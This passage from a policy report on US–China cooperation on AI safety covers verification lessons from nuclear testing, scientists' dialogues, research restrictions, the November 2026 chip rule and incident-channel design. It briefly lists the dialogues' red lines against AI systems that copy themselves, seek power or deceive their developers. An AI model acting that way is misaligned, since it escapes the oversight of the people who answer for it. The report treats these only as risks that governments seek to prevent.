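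The technical history offers two lessons for AI testers. They should calibrate their methods on something both sides know, as an exchange of yields would have done for the seismic stations. An open-weight model could serve the same purpose. They should also combine independent methods. Van der Vink and Paine show that if Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, their combined accuracy is

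F = K^(1/√Z)

A seismic method accurate to within a factor of 2 would usually measure a 150-kiloton explosion as between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods narrows the factor to about 1.5, which gives a range of 100 to 225 kilotons. AI testers would gain less from combining three tests that drew on the same public questions, because if those questions were in a model's training data, they could distort all three results in the same direction.

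American officials also misused the uncertainty when they told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300, which implied that the Soviet Union could safely cheat up to that level. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less, and the same chance of registering as more than 600. Officials who compare AI tests should likewise avoid treating a wide margin of error as evidence that the other side is hiding a dangerous model.

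### The American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

The United States and China had a similar programme in the mid-1990s. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met colleagues from Chinese nuclear institutes, including the academy that designs China's weapons. They worked on ways to protect and count nuclear material and to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. In July 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Protecting Chinese uranium from theft would make both countries safer, and the equipment revealed little about either side's weapons.

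The exchanges ended amid accusations of spying. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secret information about American nuclear warheads. Los Alamos had fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, two months earlier. Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised for the way the government had held him in jail.

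American intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but said they could not determine how much of its progress came from spying and how much from contacts with foreign scientists, published research and its own work. The case therefore does not establish how much damage, if any, the laboratory exchanges did. It does show that suspicion of the laboratories as a whole could end a programme on guarding nuclear material.

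American AI testers could face similar suspicion if a Chinese model suddenly improved after a joint exercise. They could defend themselves more easily if their government had approved the subjects in advance and kept a record of every file and method they shared. The testers could also work at an institute that has no access to unreleased models, so they would have fewer secrets to reveal.

Nuclear cooperation later resumed on a narrower basis. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, but competition between them has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still use the centre for unofficial talks, most recently in July 2026.

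## Supporting academic and unofficial collaboration on AI safety

Scientists and former officials can often keep talking when their governments cannot, as nuclear experts have at the training centre outside Beijing. On AI, they have done so through joint papers, scientific meetings and private talks on military uses. Governments influence these unofficial contacts by deciding who gets a visa, which research needs a licence and whether any official reads the results.

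### What governments can do

The two governments can fund a joint project without a common budget. An agency in each country would approve the same proposal and then pay its own country's team. Private donors now pay for most of the unofficial talks. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay, argues that private funding helped the talks survive the political freeze, whereas climate cooperation shrank when leaders withdrew their support. Private money may therefore suit the talks better, while public money may better suit technical research, which costs more and needs users in government.

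Scientists also need to be able to meet. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that it believes help China's armed forces. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Each government could promise to decide by a fixed date whether anyone invited to an approved safety meeting can travel.

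A third country can host people whom neither the United States nor China wants to admit. Singapore held its second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Fudan University and from Huawei, which has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019.

Researchers need to know what they may share. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 is still the basis of American policy. Under it, research that scientists intend to publish should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify what it wants to keep secret. This works well for papers but less well for conversation. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that unofficial talks could reveal AI capabilities that a government has security reasons to keep confidential. Before each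 meeting, officials could give participants a one-page list that permits discussion of published methods, rules out results from unreleased models, and names someone to ask about anything in between.

Finally, the results of these talks have to reach policymakers. According to a China Focus essay, the Americans who take part in the talks and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. The essay suggests a liaison to the standards bodies of both countries, regular briefings, and hiring officials from among the participants. A government could also promise a written reply to each joint paper within two months, which would show that officials had read it.

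Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that agreeing to do the same things matters far less than each country getting better at building AI safely. On that view, a joint project is worth funding if both teams learn a method they can use, even if they never agree on a policy.

### How much the two countries write together

American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (cited in The National, *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, 2025). Most of those papers are unrelated to safety.

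In safety research alone, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors and stayed ahead through 2022. They excluded 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the figures predate most of the public alarm about advanced AI and the recent tightening of controls. A large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

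Such counts are a rough guide. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain, so the countries' shares overlap. Databases usually classify authors by institution, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. A paper that two people worked on side by side for a year counts the same as one where a colleague supplied a dataset by email. The counts also exclude safety work that companies never publish. They show that many researchers in the two countries know each other, but they don't measure how much safer AI models have become.

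### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings of scientists began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio convened them with Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed the statements from the later meetings in Beijing and Venice, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

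There had been five meetings by spring 2026, each of which produced a statement:

| Meeting | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Register the most capable models and have outsiders audit them; spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their developers |
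| Venice, September 2024 | Make developers show that their systems will not cross the red lines; prepare for emergencies; fund independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines again, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The recommendations have become more specific. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* describes a first statement that covered risks from misinformation to the possible loss of human control. The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) printed in full, focuses on cyberattacks and dangerous biological knowledge. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They asked governments and developers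 to set thresholds at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and to write those thresholds into law. For open-weight models, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

Effects on policy are harder to find. The participants have good access, and Hinton discussed safety in private meetings in China around the Shanghai dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI, the first time he is known to have done so. But contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University publication, doubted that he meant the same thing as the scientists. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power.

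In the London statement, scientists asked the United States and China to act together against misuse by non-state actors, and a month later Bessent announced talks on that subject. Mythos is a more likely cause of the talks than the statement, since it had alarmed both governments by then. The scientists may have given officials a ready-made description of the problem, but no official has publicly credited them with the decision.

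### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

A smaller group has concentrated on military AI. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held their first round of talks in October 2019 and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The participants met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Several participants explained how the talks work at an event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

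The participants in the talks published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, including one on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought these were among the most useful documents. The memos made it harder for people who wanted to field military AI quickly to argue convincingly that the other country did not understand the dangers and would cut corners anyway.

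The two teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and later games put Americans and Chinese on the same team. Each side tended to propose the situation it feared most, so the choice of scenarios was also informative.

Their most visible product is a pair of glossaries. Each side wrote its own definitions to show the other what it meant, though people often call the result a joint glossary. The Americans published theirs in August 2024, added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risk at a round in Munich in February 2025, and that each defined nine of them.

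Exact definitions can reveal surprising differences in what people mean by the same term. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. An attack that killed ten million Americans but left the country otherwise intact would not qualify, because 20% of the population is nearly 70 million people. If a Chinese official called a long power cut in one province "catastrophic", the two sides would mean very different things by the word. The American experts stress that their definitions are not official, so a negotiator could use them but could not hold the US government to them.

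Supporters of the talks link them to the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the talks, said the progress came from the glossary. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, said only that the participants had agreed on the principle and that the two presidents had later endorsed it.

The dates count against Forrest's version. Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) says the statement took more than a year of official negotiation. The glossary came out less than three months before the summit, so the governments were already working on the statement by then. Sullivan considered unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for official ones. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) presented the leaders'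 statements on AI as building on a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and on resolutions at the United Nations.

Kahl's more modest claim is plausible. He was a senior Pentagon official until 2023, and the participants had discussed AI and nuclear weapons in their scenarios for years. They could have told their governments that the other side would probably accept the principle, but there is no way to tell whether such advice made a difference unless one of the negotiators describes it. Xiao, who has taken part since the beginning, thinks the talks achieved their original aim of mutual understanding, but admits that political tension limited their progress and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder to hold.

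### What the Cold War record shows

The Pugwash conferences are the usual evidence that unofficial contacts matter. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries met privately, as individuals, in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Pugwash and its leading organiser, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Admirers credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations to detect underground tests, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow besides the stations, so they left underground tests out of the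 treaty and the stations were not needed.

The case that unofficial talks influenced policy is stronger for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash and in a smaller study group that defences would only make the other side build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first rejected this argument, as Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Americans in 1967. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet documents and interviews to argue that the scientists helped persuade Soviet leaders. Other reasons could explain the change. The Soviet defences around Moscow worked poorly, the United States was preparing to build its own, and both countries wanted to save money. People who attended the meetings also had reason to remember them as important.

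The US National Academy of Sciences set up its arms control committee in 1980, and from 1981 it met regularly with a Soviet counterpart. The Soviet members included Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, physicists who went on to advise Mikhail Gorbachev. Participants and some scholars credit these contacts with helping to persuade Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures could defeat Reagan's planned space-based defences. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles be tied to limits on those defences. The committee's contribution to this change is impossible to isolate. The evidence comes largely from memoirs and interviews, Soviet scientists had also made their own calculations, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, was publicly urging the same change.

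Unofficial contacts can also spread a false story. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet medical officials visited the National Academy of Sciences in Washington in 1988 and, unable or unwilling to tell the truth, blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a respected Harvard biologist, found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that the spores had come from a military site.

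The record suggests that scientists gave leaders ideas and arguments to use when those leaders wanted an agreement, but could not make an unwilling government agree. Scientists had the most influence when they could speak to a leader directly.

### The case for restriction

Joint research has spread knowledge in both directions between China and other countries. Critics of cooperation can point out that researchers take useful knowledge home with them, and Bucknall and colleagues describe how Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, and other joint ventures helped China's technology industry grow. But in 2015 a team at the same laboratory published a design for deep neural networks that greatly advanced the field and that developers everywhere adopted.

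Military links are a second concern. Several leading Chinese universities do research for the armed forces, and a safety project could give their engineers access to American methods or computers. A professor may have no military links even if another laboratory at the same university does. American universities already check partners against sanctions lists and export rules, but Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these checks cover the risks of a particular technology. A university could confirm that a Chinese partner was not on any list and still approve a project that taught both teams how to make a model more dangerous.

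Chinese participants may also be under pressure. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work, so an honest scientist might have to report what an American colleague told her. China Focus notes that Western researchers also wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving his own view or the government's, since many of the relevant institutes have official ties. The Sverdlovsk visit shows that this worry is reasonable. It is a better reason to choose subjects in which each team can check the other's work than to end contact.

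### What restriction has cost

The United States tried a tougher approach with the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. Prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. MIT Technology Review found in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in February 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

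In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the programme's last months. They found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% felt pressure to leave the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. The respondents chose to take part, so frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. The researchers also tracked scientists who moved, using the addresses on their papers. Departures of experienced Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and in 2021 about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and Chinese recruitment must explain some of this.

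Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those with partners in other countries, and the effect was clearer in citations to their papers than in the number of papers they wrote. Comparing the two groups removes much of the pandemic's effect, so this is better evidence that the investigations did harm.

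These studies show that the policy harmed some people who had done nothing wrong, but not that it did more harm than good, because none of them measured the secrets it may have protected. Isolation also does more harm now that China produces more of the world's new research. According to The Strategist, a journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, China's share of research in 74 critical technologies has grown from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%.

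### The narrower science agreement

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in January 1979, and the two governments usually renewed it every five years. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December, the governments signed a new version that runs for five years from the date of the lapse.

The State Department said that the new agreement covers only basic research between government agencies and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The agreement also added rules on researchers' safety, fair data sharing and settling disputes. A joint AI safety project between two government laboratories would therefore need another basis. University researchers can still work together, because the agreement never governed private contacts, but they lose a sign of official approval that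 might reassure university lawyers.

The AI passages that the two governments published in September 2026 did not reopen the agreement. The governments could add a short annex to it that lists the permitted subjects for safety research. This would be simpler than arguing about whether AI as a whole is too sensitive.

### Screening two projects

Suppose American and Chinese universities propose two joint projects. In one, the teams would develop a way to confirm that a company released the same model it tested. The company would record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights during the test, and an outsider would compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. In the other, the teams would find out how much a model can be made to help someone who wants to modify a pathogen.

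A reviewer could begin with the usual checks on partners and funding, then ask about each of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identified, and finally ask whether outsiders can check the work:

| Question | Confirming which model a company tested | Drawing out biological abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Would the work make AI more capable? | No, it confirms a fact about an existing model | Yes, a technique that succeeds produces a more dangerous model |
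| Could one side gain more? | Little, if both use public models | Yes, if one team knows better techniques |
| Could it expose secrets? | Only if the teams visit data centres or use unreleased models | Yes, about pathogens and about gaps in safeguards |
| Could a partner cause harm? | A partner could hide a flaw that lets a cheat pass | A partner could pass the results to a weapons programme |
| Can outsiders check the work? | Yes, the teams can publish all of it | No, publication would help terrorists |
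| Decision | Approve, with conditions | Refuse as a joint project |

The first project is fairly safe because its useful result is also safe to publish. Each team could try to deceive the other's version, for example by recording one model's fingerprint while running the test on another, and outside programmers could look for hidden flaws. The teams would have to use open-weight models and stay out of company data centres. Even then, the reviewer should reject the project if the Chinese partner turned out to be a military laboratory.

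In the biological project, the valuable result is also dangerous, because it shows both teams how to get more harmful help from a model. They would learn this even if every scientist were honest, and no contract could undo it. A more trustworthy partner would reduce the risk of deliberate misuse but would not stop this knowledge from spreading to both teams.

Each government can still study this important question at home. The scientists in London also recommended that the leading AI countries build their own capacity to test models for biological risks. The two universities could then submit a different proposal, on how companies that make DNA to order should check their customers. They could compare identity checks and rules for refusing orders without asking a model to design anything.

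## Keeping the arrangement running and judging whether it works

American and Chinese officials have agreed in principle to warn each other about AI incidents, and at least the American side also expects to compare testing practices. Whether they are still cooperating in three years depends largely on who is responsible for the work and on whether either government ties the talks to its other disputes.

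### From a summit to regular work

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could be based in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If each shift has a duty officer, an AI specialist and an interpreter, about fifteen people per government would be enough.

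Those people also need permission to share information. The Asia Society reports that under a June 2026 executive order, American security agencies are to judge the cyber abilities of the most advanced models against a classified benchmark. An American duty officer might therefore know that a model had crossed the benchmark's threshold but be unable to tell Beijing what that threshold was. Much of what CAISI knows comes from voluntary arrangements with companies, which may not want their test results to reach a Chinese ministry. Each government could write down in advance what a duty officer may release alone and what needs a superior's approval. The officer also needs a way to alert senior officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

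Officials can test whether these permissions work by running an exercise. Suppose the two sides rehearse an invented incident in which the American team has to release a company's log files. If the release takes four signatures and eleven hours, officials can change the rule before a real incident occurs.

Regular dates matter as well, because officials who meet only around summits tend to prepare announcements. Xiao would like a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Trump and Xi also agreed on a bilateral Board of Trade at the May summit that revived the AI dialogue. The board began operating in late September, and its agriculture working group first met in Beijing on 23–24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI dialogue started at about the same time but has no announced working group with a subject of its own.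 A working group doesn't guarantee results, however. The first accounts of the Shenzhen summit still gave no starting date for the tariff cuts negotiated under the board, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### Finance ministry, foreign ministry or technical body

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can give orders. The choice of lead agency determines whether the dialogue has to work around a lack of expertise or a lack of authority.

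The US Treasury currently leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump put Bessent in charge of. Bessent can reach the president, and his counterpart He Lifeng is a vice-premier with influence over China's economic planners. But the Treasury has not usually played a large part in AI policy, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched. His authority is also partly personal, so his successor might not have it.

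Foreign ministries have diplomats who can keep a dialogue going for years. The State Department's arms control bureau already works on escalation and emerging technology, so it would suit talks about military AI. The Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would suit talks on testing commercial models, where so much money is at stake. China's foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI.

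A technical body would understand the subject best. CAISI has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency's experience would be useful if the talks turned to weapons, but its staff could say little about their test results.

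The China AI Safety and Development Association leaves testing to its members. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for the US government.

The most workable arrangement would probably have Bessent and He settle political questions, a standing group of testers do the technical work, and career officials run the channel. The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement like this to take one or two years to emerge.

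Its explanation of why the Geneva channel disappeared, mainly that the talks relied on generalist diplomats and White House staff, is less convincing. The incoming administration had shown little interest in the subject, so better technical staffing might not have saved the talks. But with career staff, a budget and a regular schedule, they would have been less likely to lapse through neglect.

### Trading chips for safety

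Some proposals would deliberately link the dialogue to export controls. In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would sell China more advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Singer (2026) rejects any such deal in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He wants a narrow conversation about extreme risks, which both countries have reason to manage anyway.

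A deal that trades chips for safety work is also hard to balance. The United States cannot take the chips back once they arrive, but China could slow its safety testing at any time, and American officials might not notice for months. A deal would also lead both sides to treat safety as a favour. If Beijing received chips for agreeing to report incidents, it could ask for more when the agreement came up for renewal.

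Linkage may still be useful, because a government that sees little danger to itself may need another reason to cooperate. The 2015 cyber undertaking suggests that the threat of sanctions can produce a promise. Linkage works less well for an incident channel, whose value depends on each side using it when relations are bad. If one government can withhold warnings to gain something in a trade dispute, the other cannot rely on receiving them.

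Chinese officials and scholars, by contrast, find it hard to accept that the United States wants China's help with AI risks while trying to limit its AI industry. Xiao sees a contradiction in this American policy, though she also criticises Beijing for not having published a clear agenda for the talks. She asks only that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session.

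Washington could reply that the two policies have coexisted before. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, and American and Soviet officials still negotiated ways to prevent accidents. The practice was consistent enough that both sides knew what to expect. It is still uncertain whether China will tolerate the same combination on AI, but the events of November 2026 give some evidence.

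### The chip rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department released its new rule on 16 November, as Trump was setting out for China. The rule closes a gap in the older controls, which covered the shipment of chips but left Chinese companies free to rent computing power abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it is giving a company with Chinese headquarters, or a Chinese ultimate parent, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts serving such a customer above the limit.

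Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule formally repeals the Biden administration's broader one, including its control on exporting model weights.

A lot depends on enforcement of the rule. Before it was introduced, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). The rule put at risk what the newspaper described as a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing.

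China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the AI talks did not collapse. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of that meeting still promised greater cooperation on AI. Two days later, UDN reported that the teams were still preparing for the next session, working both online and in person on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, China extended its pause on a ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

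China tolerated one large new restriction without suspending the dialogue, a better outcome than its response to the Pelosi visit in 2022 would have suggested. This does not show that Beijing now regards the subjects as separate. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Pressure is also increasing. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20% tariff on China, and that the trade truce expires on 10 January.

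The agencies involved make it harder to separate the AI dialogue from the chip restrictions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule. The department that leads the AI dialogue therefore also helped write the restriction that China most resents, and Treasury Secretary Bessent's Chinese counterparts have to discuss both with him. Bessent said on 20 November that competition did not affect the understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

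A two-week quiet period before each session would meet Xiao's request while giving up little. It would be a change from recent practice, since Trump often threatens or imposes technology measures before such meetings, as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted. American officials might also fear that China would call meetings to delay new controls. Fixing the dates a year ahead would prevent this.

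### Incidents at sea, 1972 and 1998

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

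The United States and China signed a maritime agreement of their own in January 1998. It set up meetings about safety at sea but contained no rules on how captains or pilots should behave. The table compares the two agreements.

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Keep clear of the other side's formations; no simulated attacks; agreed signals; three to five days' notice of dangerous activities | Annual talks, working groups and special meetings on maritime safety |
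| Handling of incidents | Naval attachés exchange information; yearly review | Discussion at meetings |
| Incidents before | Often put at more than 100 serious ones a year in the late 1960s | No comparable public count |
| Incidents after | Often put at about 40 a year | A fatal collision in 2001; more than 180 risky air intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, by the Pentagon's count |
| Meetings | Continued through the crises of the early 1980s, with a delay in 1985 | Interrupted several times, including from 2022 to 2024 |

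The American–Soviet figures need some caution because they come from the US Navy, and one officer might have ignored an incident that another would have reported as dangerous. But a fall from 100 to 40 is too large to be chance, since random variation around 100 would usually be about 10 in either direction. The Soviet fleet was also growing, so if anything the ships had more opportunities to collide. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

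The 1998 agreement had a much worse start. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September, in Guam. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. In December 2020 Chinese officers failed to appear for a meeting after a quarrel over the agenda. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 and resumed them in April 2024.

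The difference probably arose partly because one agreement had rules and the other had only meetings, but later events suggest that this was not the main cause. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and added rules for encounters in the air in 2015, but the Pentagon counted more risky intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023 than in the whole previous decade. American commanders said that these fell sharply after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, although the rules had not changed. Political instructions to the pilots seem a better explanation. Russian jets also flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic in April 2016, when the 1972 agreement was still in force.

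It also mattered that the Americans and Soviets shared the danger. Their ships followed each other around the world, and either crew could die in a collision. American aircraft and ships regularly operate near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom come so close to the American mainland. China may therefore benefit from keeping these encounters risky if the risk discourages the Americans from coming. Chinese officials have reportedly compared safety rules for such encounters to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

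Finally, China claims a legal right to restrict military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the United States rejects this claim. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement did not settle such legal disputes either. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The two governments resolved the legal question in a separate statement the following year and kept the 1972 agreement in force. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones attributed much of the agreement's success to the two navies, which shared an interest in avoiding accidents and handled complaints out of public view.

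AI has features of both cases. An American or Chinese AI agent could break into the other country's networks, so both countries are exposed in principle. But American companies have disclosed most of the known incidents so far. If this continues, Americans would send most of the notices and might come to see the channel as giving information to a rival and getting little back. Routine notices of flaws in software that both countries use would give each side a reason to keep taking part. As with the dispute over surveillance, an incident agreement cannot resolve the dispute over chips but can operate alongside it if both governments allow that.

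### A launch-data centre that never opened

An agreement can also fail before anyone uses it, as happened with a planned US-Russian centre for sharing missile-warning data. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. In 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data from their early-warning systems. American and Russian officers tried this together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case the date change made computers report false launches. On 4 June 2000 Clinton and President Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to build a permanent centre in Moscow, which officials hoped to open within about a year.

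The centre never opened. Officials could not agree on whether the United States should pay Russian taxes on its equipment or who would be liable if something went wrong. The dispute over American missile defences then made the project less attractive to Moscow. Obama and Medvedev tried to revive it in 2009 but failed.

The dispute over taxes and liability may have been more a symptom than a cause. The two governments agreed on liability for a plutonium disposal programme in 2006, so they could solve such problems when they cared enough. The temporary centre had a fixed deadline and closed after a few weeks, which left fewer legal issues to dispute.

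American and Chinese negotiators could learn from this to settle a channel's dull legal terms early. Suppose an American warning about an AI agent leads a Chinese port to shut down its computers for a day, and the warning turns out to be wrong. The port's owners might demand compensation from the American government, which would make American officials slower to send the next warning. The agreement could say that neither government will seek damages for a warning sent in good faith. The negotiators could also open a temporary channel between existing offices while they work on the permanent one.

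### Activity, behaviour and harm

Governments usually report what is easiest to count, such as meetings held and messages sent, which measures activity. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence that the arrangement works, for example if a developer closes an account after a foreign warning or a ministry decides not to retaliate because it has received an explanation. The arrangement's purpose is to avoid harm, which is hardest to measure because nobody can observe a crisis that did not happen. The 1998 maritime agreement would have scored fairly well on activity in many of the years when it had little visible effect on behaviour.

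Rare events make the problem worse. If dangerous misunderstandings occur at an average rate of r a year and are independent of each other, the chance of having none in t years is

P = e^(−rt)

Suppose there would be one every five years without an incident channel, so r is 0.2. The chance of five quiet years is then 37% if the channel does nothing and 61% if it halves the risk. Five quiet years would therefore be only weak evidence that the channel works, because they are about 1.6 times as likely with a channel that halves the risk as with one that does nothing.

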